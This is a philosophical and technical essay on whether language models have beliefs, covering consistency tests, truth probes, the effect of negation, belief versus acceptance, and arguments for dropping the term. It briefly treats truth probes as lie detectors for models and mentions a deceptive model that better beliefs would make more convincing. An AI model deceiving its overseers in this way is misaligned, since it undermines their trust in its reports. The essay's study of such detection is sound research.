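A model that seems to contradict itself may still have a single degree of belief. Suppose a model puts an event at 60 per cent but declines a bet that gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it does not. The bet is worth 0.8 points on average, so declining it looks incoherent, but the model may consistently require more confidence before it bets. Smolin and Wilder estimated the confidence thresholds that models actually used and found that weaker models often had higher thresholds for bets than for equivalent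 decisions in two other framings. The strongest models came close to the thresholds they were instructed to use in all three framings.

An interpretivist who can adjust the threshold for each framing after seeing the answers risks explaining away too much. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a harder test that used the same α and β for every framing. They fitted the rule on two framings and predicted decisions in the third, then fitted it on two domains and predicted the third, then did both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were clearly worse than when the researchers fitted each kind of decision separately. A single degree of belief therefore predicts the strong models' decisions well without special adjustments, but it doesn't do so for the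 weaker models.

### One number or two

Smolin and Wilder tested whether z blends two states, perhaps one that governs what a model says about the odds and another that governs what it decides. They allowed each case two hidden numbers instead of one. The numerical estimate still depended only on the first number, but every other answer could depend on both. They then hid one answer at a time and predicted it from the other fifteen, for all nine models in all three domains. The predictions were almost exactly as accurate as with one number.

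If a model had separate states for stating and deciding, and these differed in ways that varied from case to case, a second number should have improved the predictions. Suppose the first state stood at 0.2 and the second at 0.6 for one patient, and the values were reversed for another. A single number per patient could not then predict both the estimates and the decisions correctly. Adding a second number produced no detectable gain, which is evidence against splitting belief in this way for these tasks. The weaker models' answers were hard to predict with one number, and a second number did not make them easier to predict, so their inconsistency does not seem to come from two well-organised kinds of belief.

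The test can detect two states only if they have different values. If the patient's profile always set both states to the same value, one number would predict every answer even if two mechanisms produced the answers. Researchers would have to intervene on the model's activations to separate the two, which Smolin and Wilder did not do. The test could also have missed a small or rare second influence, since each domain had only about 100 test cases. An interpretivist would not be troubled by two states that never lead to different behaviour, because dividing the term would not improve any prediction.

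### Who holds the belief

The number z has to describe the belief of some particular thing. "ChatGPT" might refer to a set of trained weights, to the model as it runs in one conversation, or to the character the user seems to be talking to. The choice affects whether belief has to be divided into kinds, because two conflicting answers may come from two believers with the ordinary kind of belief rather than from one believer with two kinds.

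In the main study, the model answered the sixteen questions about a case separately, reasoning afresh each time. The z that predicted its answers was therefore common to all these runs. To find out how much a single run adds, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without stating a probability. In a game of Werewolf, for example, one line of reasoning might focus on a player's evasive answers and another on her vote against a villager. They then continued each line of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time. With 30 cases in each domain, this gave 750 probabilities per model and domain.

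Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. In a further experiment, the researchers asked all sixteen questions after each line of reasoning. Answers from the same line generally gave better predictions, sometimes much better, but answers from a different line usually still had some predictive value. The weights thus seem to give every run similar beliefs, which then develop differently in each run.

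Philosophers have reached a compatible view by a different argument. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report that Chalmers rejects the idea that the model itself holds beliefs, partly because it does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one context to another. A particular machine is also a poor candidate, because successive messages in one conversation may go to different data centres, and one chip may process many conversations at once. This leaves the running instance, which is the model as it works through a single conversation, whatever hardware it runs on.

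Chalmers prefers a conversation thread, which would survive a switch to a different model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the new model receives the words of the conversation but not the internal states behind them. They describe an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the line and influenced the words that led up to that word. A second model that took over mid-line would have to form its own plan and might choose another rhyme.

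They also take seriously the idea that beliefs belong to personas, stable characters such as the helpful assistant that developers train models to play, and cite evidence that the direction in a model's activations that encodes truth depends on the persona. If that is right, the result of a truth probe applied while a model plays a conspiracy theorist may be weak evidence of what the assistant believes.

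Interpretivists can therefore easily answer the charge that models are inconsistent, perhaps too easily. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, since a slight change in wording can produce very different behaviour. They consider the reply that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. They also consider the reply that a single agent has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe.

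An interpretivist could make sense of almost any set of answers by positing enough agents. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whose version of interpretivism Beckmann and Butlin summarise, guard against this by requiring interpreters not to divide the system too finely. Building on the branching experiment, researchers could apply this rule by asking a model the sixteen questions under two personas and checking how well the z inferred from one persona's answers predicts the other's. If it predicted them well, there would be little reason to posit two believers.

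### Prediction and belief

The study's tasks suit a single number because every unknown has only two possible answers, so one probability can describe a belief about it. If exactly one of eight players is the werewolf, it takes seven probabilities to describe someone's beliefs about who it is, however unified those beliefs are. The model also has the same information about a case each time it answers, so the study doesn't test how it would respond to new evidence. Li and colleagues argue that one number is not enough in that situation.

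The prompts may also encourage coherence. Every one asks the model to reason before it answers, and twelve of the thirteen decisions specify a threshold, costs or payoffs. A capable model could write down an estimate of 40 per cent, compare it with a stated threshold of one third and answer yes. That would show that it can apply a rule consistently, but not that the same estimate guides it when nobody has mentioned probabilities. The remaining decision in each domain, which specifies no threshold, costs or payoffs, is a better test, though even there the model only gives a written answer to a hypothetical question.

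Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. For example, a risk calculator could work out a patient's chance of kidney disease from a fixed formula and fill in all sixteen answers by rule. One number would predict its answers perfectly, yet few people would say that it believes the patient is ill. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems, and the calculator seems to illustrate the problem.

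An interpretivist can reply that beliefs come as a package with desires and other beliefs, as Goldstein and Levinstein put it, and that the calculator has no desires or other beliefs. A language model can also judge Werewolf players and forecast experiments, and what researchers learn about its decisions in two of these domains helps them predict its decisions in the third. This distinguishes the model from the calculator, but three sets of hypothetical questions are weak evidence for a whole package of beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein find stronger signs of such a package in coding agents, which break a goal into steps, test their work and change course when a plan fails. They still consider the question open, partly because users set the agents' goals.

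Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to find the question easier to settle, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states but much less evidence about its behaviour than about people's. Smolin and Wilder's results give researchers something specific to look for. If z corresponds to a single internal representation, some pattern of activations should rise and fall with z from case to case, and changing that pattern should shift all sixteen answers together.

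## The case for one standard: criteria for a belief-like representation

A pattern of activations that rose and fell with z might not be a belief. In the kidney disease cases, it might reflect how alarming a patient's profile sounds, which would also usually rise and fall with z. Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) would help researchers distinguish the two. Researchers who shared this standard could keep the single word "belief", because anyone who used it would have to report how well the pattern they called a belief met each requirement.

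The standard applies to internal representations because the usual ways of finding out what a person believes work poorly on a model. We can learn whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow by letting them choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A model cannot collect the dollar, and might not care about it if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for a representation that functions as a belief and helps people interpret the model. A representation that nobody could measure would not qualify, even if it functioned perfectly as a belief.

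### The four requirements

Accuracy means that what researchers decode from the representation should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. A model's true beliefs should help explain why it performs well. If a model tracked truth badly and its mistakes didn't affect its performance, calling the tracking state a belief would explain nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where it makes sense to start with whether it is raining and leave monetary policy for later. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given the text it has read, but rejected this because it is hard to say which falsehoods a system should reasonably believe after reading most of the good writing on the internet.

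Accuracy is not enough to show that a probe detects truth, because researchers can score it only on settled questions. Settled truths are usually also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners, so a probe that detected any of these properties would score about as well as one that detected truth. Disputed claims, such as that most people benefit from multivitamins, might separate these properties from truth, but there are no agreed answers to score the probe against.

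Coherence means the decoded beliefs should be consistent with one another. If the reading for "Paris is in France" is 0.95, the reading for "Paris is not in France" should be about 0.05, and the reading for "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should be no higher than 0.95. Two ways of saying the same thing, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should get the same reading. Researchers can test this without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's readings for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

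Coherence alone is too weak to show that a representation is a belief, because many other things are coherent too. Suppose a probe detected what would be true if Napoleon had won at Waterloo. The probabilities it gave to each claim and its negation could sum to one even if the model believed none of the claims the probe marked as true.

Uniformity means that the same decoding method should work for every subject. It comes in degrees, from a single direction in a single layer that encodes truth for every sentence to no consistent direction even within a narrow subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall in between. If one direction encoded truth for both cities and medicines, but pointed the opposite way for medicines, they would count that as two decoding methods. A uniform representation would let researchers read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they do not know,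 which is the main reason for wanting a probe. But uniformity is not enough to make a representation a belief, since a model may also encode whether a noun is plural in the same way for every subject.

The use criterion requires a model to draw on the representation, as one draws on a belief, to work out what to write. Researchers test this by changing the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine someone who is going out in the rain and asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and it recommends the newspaper. A person who still wanted to stay dry but no longer believed that umbrellas help might do the same.

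It is usually hard to test whether a model uses a representation as a belief. Damaging almost anything a model needs will make its answers worse, so a drop in performance does not by itself show that the damaged part was a belief. The effects of a belief also depend on the model's goals. More true beliefs would make an honest model more informative and a deceptive model more convincing. The effects of changing a grammatical feature are easier to predict. If researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely as the next word and "are" less likely.

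All four requirements are matters of degree, since even people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' probabilities were rarely exactly coherent but generally needed only modest adjustments to become so. For example, readings of 0.7 for a claim and 0.4 for its negation add up to 1.1, and lowering each by 0.05 would make them coherent. Readings of 0.9 and 0.8 would need changes seven times as large, but a pass-fail test would count both pairs simply as incoherent.

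The evaluator in the earlier example concluded that the model was lying, but her truth probe had picked up how often people write each sentence. This standard would have required her to test the probe on rarely written truths and popular myths, and to check whether changing the state it read also changed the model's answers. Either test could have exposed the mistake, and neither requires a new word. Under the same standard, measures that rely on output alone, such as counting repeated answers, would be evidence about a model's beliefs but would not identify any state as a belief.

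The same requirements can apply to words other than "belief". *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies them to emotion in language models and finds the strongest evidence for use, because changing the candidate states changes what models do. The evidence for coherence is partial, and uniformity across subjects remains unproven. Accuracy has no direct counterpart for emotion, because researchers cannot check a probe for sadness against the facts as they can a probe for truth.

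### Truth probes and the word "not"

The requirements grew out of the failures of early truth probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the same two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, tested two methods for reading a model's beliefs from its activations. Azaria and Mitchell had relied on accuracy alone, training probes on statements labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues had looked for readings that were consistent with one another, which is a form of coherence.

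Azaria and Mitchell's data contained statements such as "Penguins can fly" but none such as "Penguins cannot fly". In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein report that adding negated sentences to a set of common facts cut the probes' accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. The probes failed even after some training on other negated sentences. Burns and colleagues' method was also unreliable when a negation changed the wording.

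In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found cases in which truth seemed to lie along different directions even for simple, closely related statements, such as affirmative and negated sentences about cities. One of their hypotheses was that models represent the truth of various types of statement but have no single feature for truth.

A year later, *Truth is Universal* (Bürger et al., 2024) offered an explanation that kept a single general truth direction and added a second, polarity-sensitive one. The general direction runs from false to true for both affirmative and negated sentences. The polarity-sensitive direction runs from false to true for affirmative sentences but from true to false for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found both directions in models of several sizes from the Llama and Gemma families.

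Two sentences are enough to show why a probe trained only on affirmative sentences fails:

- Paris is the capital of France.
- Paris is not the capital of France.

Suppose a model's activations consist of just two numbers, the positions along the general direction and the polarity-sensitive one. "Paris is the capital of France" is true and affirmative, so it sits at (1, 1). "Paris is not the capital of France" is false, so its first number is −1. Its second number is 1 because false negated sentences lie at the same end of the polarity-sensitive direction as true affirmative ones.

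Researchers now train a probe on affirmative sentences. The true ones sit at (1, 1), and the false ones, such as "Lyon is the capital of France", sit at (−1, −1). A probe that adds the two numbers gives every true sentence a score of 2 and every false one a score of −2, so it makes no mistakes. But it gives "Paris is not the capital of France" a score of −1 + 1 = 0, which is on the boundary. If the second number were 1.5 instead of 1, the score would be 0.5, and the probe would classify the false sentence as true. The researchers could not have found this problem using the training sentences, because the two numbers always have the same sign in an affirmative sentence. Once they include negated sentences, only the first number separates true from false in every sentence.

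The second number is 1 for both sentences because both link Paris with being the capital of France, and the word "not" doesn't change that number. In this example it behaves more like a stored association than a judgement about whether the sentence is true. A probe that added the two numbers would therefore combine two of the things that "belief" could refer to. Here a coherence test was enough to reveal the problem, which supports the view that researchers need better tests more than new words.

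### How well current models meet the requirements

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) reported tests of all four requirements in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, presented at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. They also trained probes on single attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer.

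Mendozza and Søgaard's probes detected truth well in large models, which satisfies the accuracy criterion. Steering activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed what the models did, which satisfies the use criterion. To test coherence, they calibrated the probes and tried them across datasets, and they judged the result moderate. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, which is evidence of uniformity. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts.

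The moderate result for coherence matters more than the strong one for accuracy, because Azaria and Mitchell's probes were also accurate but failed when statements were negated with the word "not".

The evidence on uniformity also conflicts. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions emerged in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for tasks that required reasoning. Instructing a model to judge whether statements were correct changed both the directions and how well probes generalised. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation improved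 the results considerably. This suggests that some of the failure came from where in the conversation the researchers took their reading, not from a change in what the model represented.

Diverse training data could have produced Mendozza and Søgaard's uniform directions in two ways. It may have helped the probes isolate one general direction, as negated sentences do in the Paris example, or it may have led them to combine several separate directions. Suppose a model encodes truth about cities in one number and truth about medicines in another, and each number is 0 for sentences about the other subject. A probe that adds the two numbers will classify both kinds of sentence correctly, even though the model has no shared representation of truth.

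Researchers can check whether the probe has found a general direction for truth or only combined separate ones by testing it on a subject it wasn't trained on. If the model encodes truth about the meanings of words separately, the combined probe will do no better than chance on sentences about words, but a probe that has found a general direction should still work.

Even a general direction might not work equally well for everything in a model's training data. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) extends the work on two directions by asking how the number of dimensions depends on a small model's knowledge. If the number varies, researchers will need to test probes on obscure facts as well as famous ones.

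### Whether uniformity assumes what it should test

Critics of the word "belief" could object that the uniformity criterion assumes the word should cover a single state. A model might track the truth about places with one representation and the truth about sums with another. Both could be accurate and coherent, and the model could use both as a person uses beliefs. Under the standard, the lack of a shared representation would make the model a worse candidate for having beliefs, but a critic would say it has two kinds of belief.

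Herrmann and Levinstein concede that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single belief-like representation. They also acknowledge that uniformity is a practical requirement. Researchers could not monitor what a model believed if they had to search for the relevant state again with every new sentence.

Their best reply is that a model can fail the test. They treat Marks and Tegmark's results on negated sentences as weak evidence against uniformity. The standard is therefore a way to look for a unified state, not a guarantee that one exists, and a failure would be informative.

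Herrmann and Levinstein add that better methods may reveal uniformity that simple probes miss. Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better at later layers for sentences with more complex logical structure. That would make sense if a model judged "A and B" by judging A and B separately and then combining the results. If researchers could predict from a sentence's structure which layer to read, Herrmann and Levinstein would call the representation highly uniform, even though its location changed from sentence to sentence.

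This flexibility could make the requirement too easy to meet. A list such as "for places, read direction one; for sums, read direction two" is also a rule for finding the right direction, and a long enough list would make any set of separate representations look uniform. But such a list gives no direction for a subject that is not on it, so researchers could guard against this by fixing their rule before they test it on a new subject. If only lists of this kind ever worked, critics would have good evidence of several representations.

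They would still need to show that these representations were different kinds of belief. If two representations in a model responded to evidence in the same way and had the same effects on its choices, they would have the same functional role, and one word would suit both.

### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026) raise the other objection in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They argue that a state could meet all four requirements and be an acceptance rather than a belief. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. Friedman and Duede take the distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who developed it in 1992.

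Friedman and Duede distinguish beliefs, which respond to evidence and do not vary with context, from acceptances, which vary with what is at stake. A climber may think an old rope is very likely sound. On a short, easy slope she treats the matter as settled and uses the rope. Above a cliff she refuses to rely on it, although she has learned nothing new about it and still thinks it just as likely to be sound. Her belief has not changed, but she no longer accepts that the rope is sound. If she then reads that the manufacturer has recalled the rope, her belief should change, whatever the slope.

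Acceptances influence what people do, concern all sorts of subjects and must be somewhat coherent. They would also tend to score well on accuracy, since people accept most of the settled facts that researchers put in test sets. A probe that read a model's acceptances could therefore do well on all four requirements.

Chalmers (2025) similarly says in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that interpreting AI systems requires identifying their attitudes as well as the propositions those attitudes concern. Someone can believe that Australia will win the Ashes, hope that it will, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Finding a representation of Australia winning would not show which of these attitudes a model had.

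Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough to make such distinctions, and propose to start from behaviour. They would observe what a model does across many conversational settings, and suggest four ways to vary those settings:

- its training or standing instructions;
- the kind of prompt, such as a request for information or an attempt to persuade;
- the tools it can use, such as a search engine or an email account;
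- how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

They borrow an argument from neuroscience about fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Researchers had carefully mapped how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. The researchers realised only from watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly came from other fish, while prey produced much more local ones. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, studying behaviour might help interpretability researchers decide which internal states to look for.

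The best reply on behalf of the four requirements is that behaviour alone cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. Suppose an agent that manages a company's servers has seen evidence in a log that last night's backup succeeded. It deletes a scratch file without further checks, but checks the backup again before deleting the customer database. Two explanations predict these same actions. The agent may have accepted that the backup was complete in the first case but not in the second, or it may have been 90 per cent sure in both cases and sensibly required more certainty before risking the database.

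A probe could help to show whether the state is a belief or an acceptance. Researchers would record the candidate state for the scratch file and the database, with the same log but different stakes. A belief should give a reading of about 0.9 each time, while an acceptance should give a high reading for the scratch file and a much lower one for the database. Researchers would then keep the stakes the same and change the log to report a failed backup, which should lower the reading if the state is a belief. The experiment would in effect extend the uniformity criterion from different subjects to different stakes. Friedman and Duede could welcome it, since they see some value in studying models' internal states and object mainly to studying them in isolation.

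Researchers would need to make sure the stakes did not act as evidence. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can base its response on anything in its prompt or missing from it. A warning that the database is irreplaceable might suggest that something is wrong with the backup, and so lower even a genuine belief. One control would be to make the opposite mistake harmful, for example by saying that an unnecessary delay would take a hospital offline. If the reading fell when wrongly trusting the backup would be harmful and rose when wrongly doubting it would be harmful, the reading would be following the stakes.

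Smolin and Wilder's results offer some indirect evidence that strong models have a degree of belief that does not vary with the stakes. The strongest models did not appear to require more confidence than their instructions implied, as they would have if their estimates had fallen whenever a false alarm became worse. But the stakes in the questions were hypothetical.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) found that a model takes back a wrong answer only when its internal state while writing indicates that it "believes" the answer is incorrect. Steering the model towards that state made it more likely to try to verify the answer, which is good evidence that the model uses the state. Yet these "beliefs" often disagreed with what the model appeared to know when asked separate factual questions.

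Yang's state could be a belief that changes with context. Or, once the model has given an answer, it may accept that answer to continue, while a separate state still represents the truth. Changing the stakes could help decide between these explanations, and so could giving the model evidence against its answer midway through a reply. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements do not yet cover the second test. They leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, partly because researchers had few ways to track such changes when the requirements were written.

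## The case for dropping the term

Herrmann and Levinstein would call a state a belief if it met their requirements well enough. Eliminativists about the term think researchers would do better to stop using it. Part of their case is an old complaint that AI developers name the parts of their systems after what they hope those parts will do.

### Names that assume success

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) called program names such as UNDERSTAND "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who gives that name to a program's main loop has assumed what he needed to show, and he is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott advises him to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding (passage quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*).

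The advice applies easily to truth probes. If the evaluator who accused a model of lying about Australia's capital had called her probe's output C17, she would have reported that C17 was high while the model said "Sydney". Readers would then need to ask what C17 measured before they could infer a lie.

Mitchell finds the same problem in the names of tests. Programs outscored people on the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and similar benchmarks, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the benchmarks tested only narrow versions of the skills in their names, and many let programs succeed through statistical shortcuts. She argues that such words mislead the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems, even when the experts mean them only as shorthand. She quotes examples, such as a lead researcher's remark that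 the Go program AlphaGo "thought it would win", but does not measure the effect on anyone's research.

McDermott's complaint is about the burden of proof. A programmer who showed that G0034 performed part of what understanding involves could presumably give it back its old name. Similarly, a researcher could justify calling C17 a "belief" by showing that it meets Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. A critic who wants to drop "belief" altogether has to argue that the word can never be justified for models, or that it does harm even when it is justified.

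### What a simple chatbot lacks

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that simple chatbots do not warrant the term "belief". He imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says Burundi. She asks a chatbot and gets the same answer. Alice might remark that they both knew. Shanahan accepts this as a casual remark, like saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park, but he denies that "knew" means the same thing for Bob and the chatbot.

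Murray Shanahan's "Talking About Large Language Models" separates the bare language model, which only assigns probabilities to the next token, from the system that developers build around it. At most, the bare model knows that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", which differs from knowing where Burundi is. The model can equally well predict that "little" will follow "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact to know. An encyclopedia also contains the fact about Burundi, but nobody thinks the encyclopedia believes it.

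Shanahan allows that a whole system could have beliefs. But he thinks it can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them in light of evidence from the world, which a simple chatbot has no way to get. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he gives the example of a person who walks over to a pot, looks inside to see whether it is full of water, and reports back. He regards situations like this as the original setting for the word "belief".

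Shanahan argues that using the word "belief" for a simple chatbot does harm, because words like "believes" and "thinks" "obfuscate mechanism" and encourage people to see the system as human. He commends a group of researchers for writing instead that a model contains "factual associations". That term refers only to the first of the five things that "belief" could refer to in the Canberra example.

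As part of his argument, Shanahan wrote that the internal mechanisms of a bare model cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. This claim now looks too strong, because Mendozza and Søgaard's probing and steering results are evidence against it. Shanahan could reply that a model may sort settled truths from falsehoods and still have no way to find out that a drug was withdrawn last week.

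That reply would not apply to every current system. Shanahan says less caution is needed as developers add abilities such as interpreting images, retrieving web pages and running code. A coding agent that runs its program, sees it fail and changes its plan has done something like looking in the pot. His argument therefore supports withholding the word "belief" from bare models and simple chatbots, but gives much less reason to withhold it from agents.

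### Research that does not start from human psychology

A psychological word can also limit which experiments researchers think of. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) measured how common human-like descriptions are. They hid the name of a system in a sentence and used a small language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". Among computer science papers that mention large language models, the share of abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40 per cent in January 2023 to 48 per cent in December 2024. In a separate collection of papers on language processing, interpretability was among the topics with the highest rates. These figures measure only how researchers write, and a human-like sentence may still be accurate.

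More importantly, they point to alternatives that researchers have already tried, including one for reasoning. Developers had improved models' answers to hard problems by having the models write out their steps, as a person might when thinking aloud. Hao and colleagues instead took the list of numbers that the model computes at its final layer and fed it back in as the next input, so the intermediate steps didn't have to be put into words. Someone who pictured reasoning as inner speech might not have thought of this.

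Another alternative is to test models for the mistakes their training would tend to produce, whereas developers often give them exams written for people. McCoy and colleagues reason that a system trained to predict the next token should be sensitive to how probable a task or an example is. They found failures reflecting this sensitivity even in o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason.

The same approach could have helped with truth probes. The evaluator's probe had picked up how often a sentence appeared in the training text. A researcher who starts from next-token prediction will ask early on how that frequency affects the result, whereas one who asks what a model believes will probably look for a stable answer to each question.

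Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to use both human analogies and approaches that do without them. They credit the analogies with several advances, including the practice of getting models to write out their steps. Their examples show that research can do well without psychological concepts, but this doesn't establish the eliminativist's claim that researchers should drop those concepts.

### Machery's argument

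The philosopher Edouard Machery supplied a fuller argument for elimination, though about a different word, in *Doing without Concepts* (2009). Psychologists use "concept" for the knowledge about something that people draw on by default when they classify it or reason about it. Someone's knowledge about dogs may include a prototype, which summarises what dogs are typically like. It may also include exemplars, which are memories of particular dogs, and a theory that explains why dogs have the features they do. Put in steps, the argument runs:

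1. The term "concept" covers prototypes, exemplars and theories.
2. These differ in the information they hold and in the processes that use them, and have little in common beyond what leads psychologists to call them all concepts.
3. A scientific term is useful if scientists can discover many things that are true of whatever it covers. Few such discoveries hold for all three kinds.
4. Keeping the term encourages psychologists to look for them anyway, and to assume that a finding about one kind holds for the others.
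5. Psychologists should therefore drop "concept" and refer to prototypes, exemplars and theories by name.

Moore's *Belief and Cognitive Science* (2021) sets out a related case that Jenson made in 2016 against using "belief" in the study of people. Jenson points to experiments in which people's words and actions suggest different beliefs. In one, people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, although they knew it was fudge. Moore adds a clearer example from Clements and Perner, who gave children a version of the Maxi test with a puppet and some cheese. When the experimenter asked where the puppet would look for the cheese, 90 per cent of the children older than two years and eleven months looked towards the right place, but only 45 per cent named it. Jenson concludes that the everyday idea of belief merges several states that scientists should study separately.

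Machery's first premise applies fairly easily to language models, because researchers use "belief" for repeated answers, probabilities and representations of truth.

The second premise is harder to apply to AI models. Prototypes, exemplars and theories are candidates for the same job, since a person could use any of them to decide whether an animal is a dog. Several of the things called beliefs in a model look more like stages in one process. For example, a stored association between Australia and Canberra raises the probability of the word "Canberra", and the model then gives that answer. These stages are very different, but that doesn't show that the model has several kinds of belief. A critic would need to find two states in a model that do the job of a belief in different ways.

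The third premise is weaker for belief than for concepts. Knowing that someone has a concept of a dog helps us little in predicting what they will do, but if we know they believe the dog next door bites, we can predict a good deal about what they will say and infer, and which side of the road they will walk on. At least for strong models, Smolin and Wilder's single number supports predictions of this sort.

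The fourth premise carries over best. Moore explains how such errors arise with the word "innate", which people apply both to traits that develop regardless of environment and to traits that every normal member of a species has. A trait can have one of these properties without the other. A genetic disease may develop in any environment, yet most people do not have it, while some birdsongs are typical of a species although each bird has to learn them. Someone who hears only that a trait is innate may wrongly infer that it has both properties.

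The word "belief" can lead to the same mistake. A reader who learns from a probe that a model believes something may infer that the model will still believe it when given a misleading prompt. That inference is unsafe, because Dies and colleagues' probe and prompt gave different rankings of subjects by stability.

Even if all four premises held for models, researchers might prevent the errors with a smaller change, such as keeping the term but dividing it into subtypes.

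### Rewriting a claim about belief

Suppose an evaluator tests a chat assistant that advises doctors and reports that "the model believes the drug is safe". An eliminativist would ask her to replace the sentence with what she found. With invented numbers, she might write:

- In 100 separate conversations, the model answered "yes" 94 times when asked whether the drug is safe.
- A probe trained on statements about other medicines gave "The drug is safe" a score of 0.9, using activations from the model's twentieth layer.
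- When we shifted the activations at that layer towards "false", the model recommended the drug to 30 per cent of test patients instead of 80 per cent.

The first two statements report measurements, and the third is about a mechanism. Any of them could be true while the others were false. An evaluator with only the first two could see that she had no evidence that the state behind the probe's score affected the model's advice, a gap that the original sentence would have hidden.

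The difference matters most when the model changes. Suppose a trial finds that the drug damages the liver, the developers retrain the model, and it now answers "no" in 97 conversations out of 100. The evaluator might report that the model no longer believes the drug is safe, and a hospital might conclude that the model has stopped recommending it. If the evaluator had the three statements in front of her, she would see that she had repeated only the first test.

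But the rewriting makes it harder to compare models. The first statement applies to any model that can answer a question. The other two refer to the twentieth layer of a particular network, and a second model may have twice as many layers or a different design. Researchers would have to decide which state in the second model corresponds to the one they found in the first. They would probably look for a state that distinguishes true claims from false ones and affects recommendations in the same way. They would then be identifying the state by its functional role, much as people do when they use the word "belief". They could invent a new name for the role, but as Moore points out, getting rid of a word does not guarantee getting rid of the concept.

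The three statements are also less useful for prediction than "The model believes the drug is safe". They don't indicate whether the model will warn a patient who is about to combine the drug with alcohol, or object when a colleague's notes call the drug dangerous. The belief statement gives some idea of what to expect, although that idea may be wrong. Shanahan himself accepts that loose talk of belief helps people make sense of a conversation and is easier than saying that a model's weights "predispose it to emit the string XYZ".

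The word "belief" also helps explain failures. A model that recommends a harmful drug may have wrong information about the harm, or may have the right information but give the harm too little weight. Developers would need to correct the model's information in the first case and its priorities in the second. An eliminativist can describe this difference without the word "belief", but will need other terms that apply to more than one model.

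### The assumptions in replacement terms

Those other terms may be no more neutral. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts to describe models without overstating what they can do. Yildirim and Paul, for example, proposed "instrumental knowledge" for statistical connections that support useful predictions without a human-like grasp of what the words mean. The new term did not settle the dispute. Goddu and colleagues replied that even "instrumental knowledge" concedes too much, because models do not know anything in the human sense.

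Terms that make models sound less human can carry assumptions too. Bender and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots" to warn against inferring understanding from fluent text. Freire and colleagues point out that the argument behind this phrase works only if words get their meaning from their connection to things outside language. Under another theory, distributional semantics, words get their meaning from their relations to other words, which a model could learn from text alone.

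Even the word "represents", which interpretability researchers often use, implies more than a probe can show. Freire and colleagues observe that models can have similar patterns of activations without being sensitive to the same property of their input. A researcher who replaced "the model believes the drug is safe" with "the model represents the drug as safe" would therefore still have to show that the pattern tracked safety. An eliminativist can fairly answer that a narrow assumption is easier to test than a broad one. Researchers could assume very little by reporting only that a probe gave a score of 0.9, but readers would then learn little about anything except that probe.

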